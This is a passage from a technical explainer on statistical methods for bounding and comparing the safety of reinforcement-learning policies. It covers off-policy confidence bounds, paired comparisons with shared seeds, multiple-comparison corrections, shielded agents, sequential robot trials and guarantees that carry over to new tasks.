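A low cut-off c removes too much of the mean, and a high one makes the range term large. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the episodes and calculate the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a cut-off that doesn't depend on the data in the bound. The best cut-off here was about 100, and the 95% lower bound was 0.154. The empirical Bernstein bound without a cut-off was −129,703, and the DKW lower bound was 0.055.

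Capping works only for lower bounds on quantities with a known minimum. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on the failure probability should use capped weights to compute a lower bound on the survival probability, then subtract that bound from 1. Capping the weights of failed episodes instead would make the policy look safer than it is.

In a second experiment, a policy chose between two types of advertisement up to 20 times for each visitor to a website. The simulator was based on real data from a large company. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With two million episodes of the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With five million, it was 0.0803.

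If the variance of the clicks is about equal to their mean, running the new policy directly would have given a similar bound after roughly 34,000 episodes, about a sixtieth as many as the old data required. But the real website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so the company could collect two million episodes in days without the risk of running an untested policy.

### Narrower intervals without a full guarantee

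In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compare the capped bound with two approximate methods, Student's t and a bootstrap that corrects for skewed data. They drew samples from a skewed distribution and calculated 95% lower bounds 100,000 times for each sample size between 20 and 2,000. The capped bound was never wrong. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

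This test is inconclusive because its distribution has too light a tail. The largest of 2,000 draws is typically about five times the mean, but the largest weighted return in the hill-climbing data was more than 1,600 times the mean. The bootstrap can't account for large weights that are missing from the sample. Thomas and colleagues say that both approximate methods may exceed the stated error rate.

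Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance by dividing the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. It also makes the estimate biased. With a single episode, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return observed under the old policy. The bias disappears as episodes accumulate, but slowly if a few weights are much larger than the rest.

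The mean isn't the only quantity that old data can bound. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the new policy's whole distribution of returns by adding up the weights of all episodes with a return of at most x:

$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le x\}.$$

The DKW band doesn't apply, because it assumes that every episode counts equally. An alternative is to bound F at several values of x with a method such as the capped bound, dividing δ among them. As with survival at several horizons, these bounds also cover the values in between. The resulting band gives valid bounds on the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR simultaneously.

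They tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommendation system and a grid world. For the mean, the intervals were competitive with those of Thomas and colleagues. For the variance, the method often needed a tenth as much data as an earlier specialised one. A bootstrap version gave much narrower intervals but has no guarantee.

### Models, density ratios and synthetic episodes

The evaluator can also reduce the dependence on weights by learning a model of the environment from the old data and running the new policy in it. The model can produce as many episodes as the evaluator wants, but an interval calculated from them does not account for the model's errors. Doubly robust estimators correct a model's predictions using weighted real outcomes.

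Density-ratio methods avoid the long product altogether. They compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. If $d_e$ and $d_b$ are these (discounted) frequencies, the new policy's mean return is

$$J(\pi_e)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_b}\!\left[\frac{d_e(s,a)}{d_b(s,a)}\,r\right].$$

Two policies that often choose different actions may still visit similar states, so this ratio can stay moderate over long episodes. CoinDICE (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calculates confidence intervals from this ratio without knowing the old policy's action probabilities. Its proofs cover both finite samples and the large-sample limit, but they depend on assumptions about the functions it fits. The approach also requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action. A hospital record that leaves out part of a patient's condition violates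 this requirement.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combines real episodes with synthetic ones from a learned model. Its method, DR-PPI, averages the returns of many synthetic episodes of the new policy. For each real episode, it compares the weighted return with synthetic returns from the same starting state, and it adds the average difference to the estimate to correct the model's bias. It uses separate data to train the model and to correct it. The confidence interval relies on a normal approximation, so its validity is proved only in the limit of many episodes.

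In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the new policy's true mean return was −0.56, but adding synthetic episodes to the real ones without the correction gave a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.006. Intervals built this way missed the true value in all four of the paper's test problems. Doubly robust intervals could instead be far too wide. For Half Cheetah, where the true return was about 1,976, an inaccurate value model made one of them more than $10^{31}$ points wide.

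DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated runs, but there were only 25 or 50 runs per problem. Even 48 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true coverage of 86%. DR-PPI's interval was about 20% narrower than the better of two ordinary importance-sampling intervals for sepsis, almost the same width for inventory control, and 4% and 9% wider in the other two problems.

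The next table summarises the status of these intervals.

| Interval for the new policy | Status | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | sound | correct action probabilities, a known minimum return |
| Band around the whole distribution | sound if each point's bound is | correct action probabilities, no untried actions |
| Student's t or bootstrap | approximate | enough episodes for the large weights to appear |
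| CoinDICE | valid under modelling assumptions | a complete record of the state, suitable fitted functions |
| DR-PPI | approximate | many real and synthetic episodes, limited weights |

### When the old data mislead

The bound is valid only if the weights are correct, which depends on knowing the old policy's action probabilities. A computer system can record these as it acts, but doctors don't state the probability with which they chose a dose, so an evaluator has to estimate it.

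Mandyam and colleagues used an inventory task where the old policy chose each of 11 order sizes with probability 9.1%, and tested the effect of errors in these probabilities. When they raised five of them by one percentage point and lowered five by the same amount, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 90%. With errors of three points, it fell to 72%. Longer episodes multiply more of these errors together.

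Actions that the old policy never tried are a different problem, because weighting can't replace missing data. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds. They rescale returns so that the worst is zero, so the missing trajectories count as zeros and can only lower the estimate. If a tenth of the new policy's episodes would involve an untried action, the weights average 0.9 instead of 1. A low average weight can therefore be a sign of untried actions, but it may also mean that the rare large weights haven't appeared.

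Weighted importance sampling loses this protection because it divides by the sum of the weights, which amounts to assuming that the untried tenth performs as well as the rest. An estimate of the failure probability is also too low if the untried actions are the dangerous ones, as it is when a failure mode is missed.

Even if the old policy tried every action, an unrecorded factor that affected both its choices and the outcomes can mislead an evaluator. Suppose an operator looks at the floor, then chooses whether a robot walks fast or slowly. Half the floors are dry. The operator chooses fast on 90% of dry floors and 10% of wet ones. A fast robot stays upright 99% of the time on a dry floor and 50% on a wet one, so a policy of always walking fast has a survival probability of 0.745. But 90% of the fast episodes in the log took place on dry floors, so the robot stayed upright in 94% of all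 fast episodes. An evaluator who doesn't know about the floors sees that the operator chose fast half the time, gives every fast episode a weight of 2, and estimates the survival probability at 0.94.

More data would only make that wrong answer more precise. If the log contains the probability the operator used each time, 0.9 or 0.1, the fast episodes on wet floors get a weight of 10 and those on dry floors 1.11. The estimate is then 0.745 on average, even though the log doesn't record whether the floor was wet. Chandak and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their bounds allow for hidden causes if the log includes the true action probabilities, but this guarantee doesn't apply when an evaluator has to estimate those probabilities from an incomplete record.

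## How are two safe agents compared?

Suppose agent A survives 980 of 1,000 episodes and agent B survives 990. A developer has to decide whether B is safer or just had better luck.

Many people would compute an interval for each agent and check whether the two overlap. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability runs from 1.2% to 3.1% for A and from 0.5% to 1.8% for B, so they do overlap. But the question concerns the difference between the agents, which needs its own interval. If the episodes are independent, an approximate one is

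$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}},$$

which runs from about −0.001 to 0.021. B could be safer by two percentage points or very slightly less safe, so the matter is open.

Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test. If each estimate has a standard error s, the intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 3.92s. But the two errors partly cancel on average, so the standard error of the difference is only 1.41s, and a difference of 2.77s is significant at the 5% level. Requiring a gap between the intervals lowers the error rate to about 0.6%, so the developer misses many real differences. If B had failed 8 times instead of 10, the separate intervals would still overlap, but the interval for the difference would run from 0.002 to 0.022, which excludes zero.

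The formula is a normal approximation with the same weaknesses as the Wald interval. For an interval with guaranteed coverage, the developer can compute a 97.5% Clopper–Pearson interval for each agent and take the smallest and largest differences those intervals allow. This gives −0.008 to 0.028, which is much wider than the formula's interval.

Overlap doesn't show that the agents are equally safe, either. To show that, the developer has to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter beforehand, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If the margin is half a percentage point and both agents fail about 1.5% of the time, this takes about 4,500 episodes of each, even if the observed failure rates are identical.

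In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested two published robot policies, Octo and OpenVLA, on putting a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76, and no test found a significant difference. The approximate confidence interval for OpenVLA's advantage runs from −4 to 20 percentage points, so OpenVLA could be far better. Snyder and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the policies are equal, and calculate that confirming a difference of this size would need a budget of about 500 trials per policy.

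### Giving both agents the same episodes

In a simulator, the developer can run both agents on the same list of random seeds, so that each seed gives both agents the same starting position and the same floor. Suppose A and B faced the same 1,000 seeds, with these results:

| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 978 | 2 |
| A fails | 12 | 8 |

In 986 episodes the agents had the same outcome, which is no evidence about which one is safer. In the other 14, only A failed 12 times and only B failed twice. If the agents were equally safe, each of these 14 episodes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be

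$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}}{2^{14}}=\frac{212}{16{,}384}\approx 0.013.$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. If the same totals had come from separate seeds, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for two independent groups, would give a p-value of about 0.10, which is inconclusive. With pairing, the evidence that B is safer is fairly strong.

Pairing helps because it removes variation that both agents share. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes on the same seed, then

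$$\mathrm{Var}(X_A-X_B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

Here $\rho$ is about 0.56, and the approximate interval for the difference narrows to between 0.003 and 0.017. Running both agents on the same 1,000 seeds gives about the same precision as running each agent on 2,100 separate episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 1%, the developer would need about 2,300 episodes of each agent with separate seeds, or 1,100 with shared seeds.

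The gain from running both agents on the same seeds depends on how much of an episode's difficulty the seed determines. It is large if some floors are slippery enough to topple almost any robot, and small if the danger comes from random pushes during the walk, because the agents soon reach different states and the same push no longer has the same effect. The simulator should use separate random number generators for the environment and the agent. Otherwise, if one agent draws an extra random number, the environment receives different numbers from then on, and the two episodes have little in common beyond the start.

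If the conditions that make one agent fall suit the other, their results are negatively correlated and sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise. The formula for separate episodes would then give too narrow an interval. Shared seeds therefore require a paired analysis, whether they make the comparison more or less precise.

For returns, shared seeds can widen a sound interval. If each return lies between a and b, a paired difference lies between −(b − a) and b − a, a range twice as wide, and Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the correlation between paired returns. In a comparison of two walking robots over 1,000 episodes, the 95% Hoeffding margin for the difference in mean return is 61 points with separate seeds and 86 with shared ones. Empirical Bernstein and betting intervals use the observed spread, so pairing can narrow them.

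### When one agent earns more and the other fails less

Suppose agent A has a mean return of 850 and agent B, which is safer, has a mean return of 820. The developer needs a rule for choosing between them.

One rule is to prefer an agent only if it is better on both measures. People who want more reward and fewer failures can accept the result even if they disagree about how much a failure matters. Each measure can also be tested at the full 5% error rate, because the developer can wrongly conclude that an agent is better on both only if the tests give a false positive on every measure where it isn't better. The drawback is that the rule often gives no answer, as with A and B. It gives none even if one agent halves the failure rate but earns a tenth of a point less reward.

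With many candidates, the same idea leads to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy can beat on one measure without losing on another. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) evaluates many randomly chosen policies and uses confidence intervals to draw a box around each one's estimated performance. The worst corners of the boxes give a front that is achievable with the stated confidence, but the search may have missed a better policy, so the best corners don't give an outer limit.

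Another rule sets a minimum survival probability and ranks the agents that meet it by reward. If the minimum is 0.98 and each bound has an error rate of 2.5%, B passes with a lower bound of 0.982, but A fails with 0.969 even though it survived exactly 98% of its episodes. If the minimum is 0.95, both pass, and A wins if its return is significantly higher than B's. Customers and regulators usually state requirements this way, and the rule prevents a high reward from compensating for too many failures.

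But survival probability stops mattering once an agent passes the threshold, so an agent at 0.951 beats one at 0.999 if it scores one point more. Whether an agent passes also depends on the number of test episodes, and a good agent can fail because the evaluator ran too few.

A weighted score subtracts a penalty c from the return for each failure. B earns 30 points less than A on average but fails one percentage point less often, so B scores higher if c exceeds 3,000 points. Each episode gets one score, so a single interval or paired test is enough to compare the agents. Small changes in return or failure rate have only small effects on the average score. Some training algorithms also use such a score. For example, Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and raise the penalty while that behaviour exceeds a limit.

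Someone has to choose the penalty for a failure, and a vendor can choose one that favours its own product. A high penalty also makes the score noisy. At 6,000 points per failure, B leads by 30 points, but the lead has a standard error of 33 points from the variation in failures alone, or 22 with the shared seeds, so a thousand episodes are too few to confirm it.

A threshold is usually the best basis for choosing between agents that are supposed to be safe, because setting one requires stating how many failures are acceptable. If the evaluator also publishes intervals for both measures, readers can apply a different threshold or their own penalty for failures.

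### Several agents and several measures

Four agents form six pairs, so testing each pair on two measures takes twelve comparisons. With more comparisons, at least one false result becomes more likely, as with bounds for several checkpoints. The Bonferroni correction sets the error rate of each of m comparisons to δ/m. The probability of at least one error is then at most δ, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual error rates.

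With twelve comparisons, each p-value must be below about 0.004, so the paired result of 0.013 would no longer be significant. If the developer only wants to know whether any of three new agents beats the current one, there are six comparisons and the limit is 0.008. Listing only the comparisons that matter before the test therefore reduces the number of episodes needed.

The Bonferroni correction works even if the results depend on one another, as they do when several measures come from the same episodes or several agents share seeds. If the comparisons are independent, the Šidák correction allows each an error rate of $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$. For 20 comparisons at 5%, this is 0.00256, slightly larger than Bonferroni's 0.0025. D'Argenio and colleagues use Bonferroni throughout because the gain is small.

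Choosing the agent with the best bound requires a correction, as choosing a checkpoint does. Vincent and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot hand that has to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran 20 plans 30 times each and chose the one with the lowest upper bound on cost, with a permitted error rate of 20%. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound for the chosen plan was wrong more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound stayed within the permitted rate. In the worst case, when all the candidates are equally good, the uncorrected confidence could fall from 80% to $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%.

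Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni and needs no further assumptions. It compares the smallest p-value with δ/m, the next with δ/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### Twelve policies, one definition of failure

In an October 2026 study, GS and colleagues imagine a company that must accept or reject a trained policy from a vendor without being able to look inside it.

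The experiments use policies trained with four algorithms on three tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, a simple vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. PPO and TRPO maximise reward and ignore safety costs, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian penalise them. An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if the episode's total safety cost exceeds 100. The next table gives the failure rates in 10,000 episodes without added noise, and the upper bound on the joint failure probability.

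| Task | Algorithm | Task failure | Safety failure | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
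| | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

A policy passes if its upper bound is at most 5%. Nine of the twelve policies would pass if only task failures counted, and five would pass if only safety failures counted, but only two pass when failures of either kind count.

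The rankings also change with the type of failure measured. On SafetyCar, PPO and TRPO tie for first on task failures but are the bottom two on safety. On SafetyPointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian is last on task failures and nominally first on safety, with 2.02% against TRPO-Lagrangian's 2.09%. That gap is far too small to be meaningful even with 10,000 episodes, and TRPO-Lagrangian is clearly ahead on joint failures.

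TRPO-Lagrangian is rejected on SafetyCar because the upper bound on its combined failure rate is just over the limit. The policy passes on task failures alone and on safety failures alone, but it rarely fails both ways in the same episode, so the combined rate is almost the sum of the two. It is still much the best of the four policies on this task, with an approximate interval of 8.3 to 9.9 percentage points for its advantage over PPO-Lagrangian.

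Its true failure probability is probably below 5%, judging by other results in the same paper. Two further sets of 10,000 undisturbed episodes gave failure rates of 4.81% and 4.59%. Pooling all three sets lowers the upper bound to about 4.95% at the same strict error rate, so a test planned with 30,000 episodes would have passed the policy. Rejecting it after 10,000 was still correct under the rule, because those episodes didn't rule out a failure probability above 5%.

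GS and colleagues repeated the test over a grid of added noise in the sensor readings and the actions, to map the conditions under which each policy is acceptable. In one grid for this policy, with disturbances of at most 6%, the failure rate stayed between 4.4% and 4.8% in all nine settings. The policy passed in two of them, with no obvious pattern, and failed in the undisturbed setting. A policy with a constant failure probability of 4.65% would pass roughly one such test in four, so chance alone would produce this mix of passes and failures. When the failure rate is this close to the limit, the map reflects chance as much as operating conditions.

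Larger disturbances do change the comparison. With 5% Gaussian noise in the sensor readings on SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate rises from 2.9% to 38.9%, and plain TRPO's from 12.3% to 26.3%. Plain TRPO goes from the worst policy to the best, although neither is acceptable. The same amount of noise in the actions makes almost no difference.

The upper bounds also depend on the safety budget. The two Lagrangian algorithms trained with a cost limit of 25, while the test allowed 100 per episode. Lowering the test budget to 25 would raise the average upper bound for TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyPointGoal under mild disturbances from 3.3% to 47.5%. The training limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still exceed 25 in many episodes.

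TRPO-Lagrangian came first on all three tasks, but each algorithm was trained with only one seed, so this is weak evidence that it is the best. If all four algorithms were equally good, one of them would still come first on all three tasks about one time in 16.

### Agents with a shield

A developer can add a shield, which blocks actions it predicts to be too dangerous, instead of penalising unsafe behaviour during training. A shield usually relies on a model of the environment, so its safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield that treated estimated transition probabilities as exact often earned a high reward but missed the required safety level when data were limited. Shields that allowed for estimation error met the requirement but earned less until they had more data.

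Published comparisons measure safety in several ways. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a shield, PPO without one, and two constrained algorithms by tracking safety and reward during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats each run 100 times and counts safety violations during training. Its unshielded agents were generally less safe, despite a strong penalty for violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also plots running totals of violations, averaged over ten seeds with standard errors. A running total shows how many violations an agent commits while it learns, but it doesn't bound the survival probability of the finished policy.

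*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to comparing finished policies. For agents that learn from a fixed data set, it reports 95% confidence intervals and the average over the worst 1% of results. With small data sets, the shielded methods' worst-case average was better than the unshielded methods' ordinary average. The two groups tended to converge as the data sets grew.

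Shared seeds work well for comparing a finished policy with the same policy plus a shield, because the two versions behave identically until the shield first blocks an action. Only episodes with a blocked action can have different outcomes, and the exact paired test uses only the episodes whose outcomes differ. The count of failures has to include unfinished tasks, because otherwise a shield that stops the robot from moving at all would look perfect.

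### Stopping a comparison early

Trials on real robots are slow, so robotics researchers have developed tests that stop once the better policy is clear. In STEP, a test by Snyder and colleagues, the evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and software works out in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each trial. The software includes as many pairs as possible while keeping the total probability of a false verdict within a set limit when the two policies are equally good. Barnard's test is a standard method for a fixed number of trials, and repeating it after every new result pushed the probability of a false verdict above that limit in their simulations.

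The next table shows how STEP would have performed on previously collected data. The first two rows use data from real robots and a 5% error rate, and the others use simulation data and a 1% error rate.

| Task | Success rates | Trials of each policy | STEP stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
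| Eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The three simulated comparisons needed a total of 392 trials of each policy instead of 1,500. Two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578. Snyder and colleagues add the 1% error rates of the three comparisons and conclude, with an error rate of 3%, that one policy is better on all three tasks. As with "better on both", the rates don't need to be added for this claim, so its error rate is 1%.

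STEP works only for outcomes of success or failure. The method in *Beyond Binary Success*, called N-SCORE, compares any scores with a known range by betting on the difference. With scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the capital after each pair of trials is

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\bigl(1+\xi_n(r_{B,n}-r_{A,n})\bigr),$$

where $\xi_n$ is the share of the capital staked on B. The evaluator concludes that B is better when the capital reaches 1/δ. In the example with shared seeds, suppose the share is always one half. The 986 equal outcomes leave the capital unchanged, and the rest bring it to $1.5^{12}\times0.5^2\approx32$, which is enough at the 5% level. With separate seeds and no failures in common, the same totals give $1.5^{20}\times0.5^{10}\approx3$, which is far too little.

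N-SCORE can use partial credit, such as the share of subtasks a robot completes. For five simulated tasks with 2,000 planned runs, STEP needed 1,280 runs using success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 598 using partial credit. On real robots, with 500 planned runs, STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE needed 286. Most of the saving comes from partial credit, because the older betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also used it and needed 604 runs in simulation and 260 on real robots. However, partial credit compares average scores instead of success rates, and a policy with the higher average score can still complete the whole task less often.

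N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on some reinforcement learning returns. On the inverted pendulum, it needed 267 episodes from each policy to distinguish one trained with PPO from one trained with DDPG, another common algorithm, while the older method needed 677. On Half Cheetah, both methods needed only eight.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines these tests with a refinement of Holm's method to compare larger groups of agents. Once the evidence settles one comparison, its share of the permitted error passes to the others. The evaluator can also use simulator results to guess which pairs will be easy to separate. A bad guess increases the number of trials needed but doesn't affect the guarantee.

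In a comparison of four robot policies, this method needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction. The reduction varies widely. On artificial data for ten policies, the total number of trials fell from 5,191 to 3,259. For 20 policies with at most 500 trials each, it fell only from 9,220 to 9,075, though the method settled 182 of the 190 pairs instead of 175.

The four policies come from RoboArena, a public leaderboard that ranks robot policies by people's preferences between pairs of them. RoboArena's method always produces a complete ranking. Among those four, it ranked one policy above another, but AnyRank, using all the trial data, found with 90% confidence that the lower-ranked policy was better. In a group of seven, AnyRank could not separate the top five after 5,106 trials because their average scores were all between 0.40 and 0.46.

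## Do the bounds hold outside the conditions tested?

Applying a bound to a policy in use assumes that the test episodes are independent draws from the distribution of episodes that will occur in use, that the policy stays the same, and that the reward and the definition of failure are correct. Vincent and colleagues list an exactly accurate simulator and independent, identically distributed runs as formal assumptions, and admit that these never hold exactly in practice.

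A bound that is correct for the test can be false where the same conditions occur in different proportions. Suppose the walking robot falls in 0.1% of episodes on dry floors and 20% on wet ones. If 1% of the test floors are wet, its failure probability in the test is 0.3%. In a building where 20% of the floors are wet, it is 4.1%. More test episodes would only make the estimate of the 0.3% more precise. An evaluator who knows that wet floors matter can bound the failure probability separately for each type of floor. Users can then combine the bounds in their own proportions, though this doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to test.

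The policy may also change, for example because a developer trains it further to make the robot faster. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, calculate how much of the old bound survives. Suppose that in every state, the new policy is at most α times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. A trajectory's probability contains one such factor per step, so over T steps no failing trajectory becomes more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely. If the old failure probability was at most ε, then

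$$\Pr(\text{failure under the new policy})\le\varepsilon\,\alpha^{T}.$$

A thousand episodes without a failure give ε = 0.003. With α = 1.01, the bound rises to 0.008 for episodes of 100 steps and reaches 1 at about 584 steps, where it is uninformative. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is very conservative for long episodes. It is most useful when a developer needs a limit before running the new policy. Their training method supports this use by keeping the policy within a chosen α.

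Results from deployment can reveal that an assumption has failed. Suppose a test gave a 95% lower bound of 0.97 on survival probability, and the robot then falls in 6 of its first 50 episodes after deployment. If its survival probability were still at least 0.97, six or more falls would occur less than 0.4% of the time. Either the original bound was one of the up to 5% that are wrong, or something has changed since the test.

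### Many episodes in few environments

Suppose an evaluator tests the robot in ten buildings, with 100 episodes in each. In 90% of all buildings the robot survives 99% of its episodes, but in the other 10%, which have polished floors, it survives only half. Its average survival probability across buildings is 0.941.

There is a 35% chance that none of the ten test buildings has polished floors. In that case, the robot survives about 990 of the 1,000 episodes, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.983, which is above the true survival probability. The bound is therefore wrong more than a third of the time, rather than the intended 5%, because the 1,000 episodes come from only ten buildings.

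Episodes in the same building resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then n buildings with m episodes each contain about as much information on the overall average as

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes. Here ρ is about 0.39, so the 1,000 episodes are worth about 25. Running a million episodes in the same ten buildings would raise that only to about 26.

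### Guarantees for a new environment

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, treat the environments themselves as random draws. They call each environment a task, and tasks may differ in their physics, starting states or goals. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the policy's mean performance in task M, and let $\mathcal D$ be the unknown distribution from which tasks come. For a threshold B, they define the policy's safety as

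$$S(B)=\Pr_{M\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\ge B\bigr],$$

which is the share of tasks where the policy's true mean performance is at least B.

Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, had already designed learning algorithms with guarantees for new tasks from the same distribution. But Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the earlier analysis treats the policy's performance in each sampled task as known, although in practice it has to be estimated. Treating the estimates as exact can seriously overstate performance. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every task and the evaluator runs ten episodes in each, about 35% of the tasks will show ten successes. Those tasks will appear to meet a success threshold of 0.95, although none does.

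Their own method has two layers. Within each of n sampled tasks, the evaluator computes a lower bound on mean performance with error rate β, using Clopper–Pearson for successes or a method such as empirical Bernstein for returns. The evaluator then counts the tasks whose lower bound is below B and calls this number k. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, S(B) is at least 1 − ε, where ε solves

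$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{n+1}-\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Bin}(n-k,\,1-\beta)<K\bigr].$$

This equation rearranges the published one. The left side is the probability of drawing at most n − K bad tasks if a fraction ε of all tasks are bad. As in Clopper–Pearson, the solution is the largest fraction that remains plausible. On the right, Bin(n − k, 1 − β) is the number of correct bounds among the n − k tasks that reached B, if each is correct with probability 1 − β. The permitted error shrinks by the probability that fewer than K of them are correct. The evaluator may try every K and keep the smallest ε, and dividing δ by n + 1 corrects for choosing among the values of K.

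Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to take five steps along a path. At each step it slips off with probability p, so it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$. Each task has a different p. The success probability is at least 0.8 when p is at most 4.4%, so S(0.8) is the share of tasks with p in that range. Their 99% bound, computed from 250 tasks with 1,000 episodes each, was below the true safety curve but close to it.

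Part of the gap comes from the bounds within tasks. With β = 0.0001, the value used in the main experiments, a task needs about 847 successes in 1,000 episodes before its lower bound reaches 0.8. Typically, only tasks with p below about 3.3% reach that count. Tasks with p between 3.3% and 4.4% meet the 0.8 threshold, but their lower bounds usually don't, so they usually count against the policy.

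The main experiments included two simulated robots, Cheetah and Walker, whose body mass and size varied from task to task by factors between 0.37 and 2.7. Returns lay between 0 and 1,000. In a third environment, Zones, a robot had to visit some coloured areas in a set order while avoiding others, and each episode counted as a success or a failure. The evaluations used 50 tasks with 100 episodes each, 100 tasks with 300 episodes each, or 200 tasks with 1,000 episodes each, at 99% confidence.

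In every environment, the guaranteed safety, averaged over ten repetitions, was lower than an estimate from ten million episodes. The two were closest where safety was high. Ten repetitions are too few to confirm an error rate of 1%, so the argument that the bounds are sound depends on the proof.

The amount of data limits what the method can show. The next table gives the best possible results, calculated for a policy that performs perfectly in every test episode.

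| Tasks | Episodes in each | Highest provable mean return | Highest provable success probability | Share of new tasks, by the theorem | Share of new tasks, by a direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 767 | 0.912 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 300 | 923 | 0.970 | 88% | 95% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 977 | 0.991 | 93% | 98% |

With the smallest data set, even a flawless policy in Zones is guaranteed only a success probability of at least 0.912 on at least 80% of new tasks.

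The last column comes from a simpler argument that gives a stronger result. If the policy's true performance in a task is below B, that task's lower bound reaches B only if it is wrong, which happens with probability at most β. The probability that a randomly drawn task's lower bound reaches B is therefore at most S(B) + β. Since the sampled tasks are independent, the evaluator can apply Clopper–Pearson to the number of tasks whose lower bounds reach B, then subtract β. With 200 tasks, the theorem gives a weaker result because it divides δ by 201 and has to allow for two wrong bounds.

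Both calculations require choosing B before seeing the data, and neither covers tasks outside the sampled distribution. A bound for robots of varying mass and size doesn't apply to a robot with a damaged leg. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the step from simulated to real tasks for future work.

### Mean performance in a new task, or its next episode

A guarantee about a new task applies to the policy's average performance over many episodes of that task, but the policy's owner may want to know how it will perform in a single episode.

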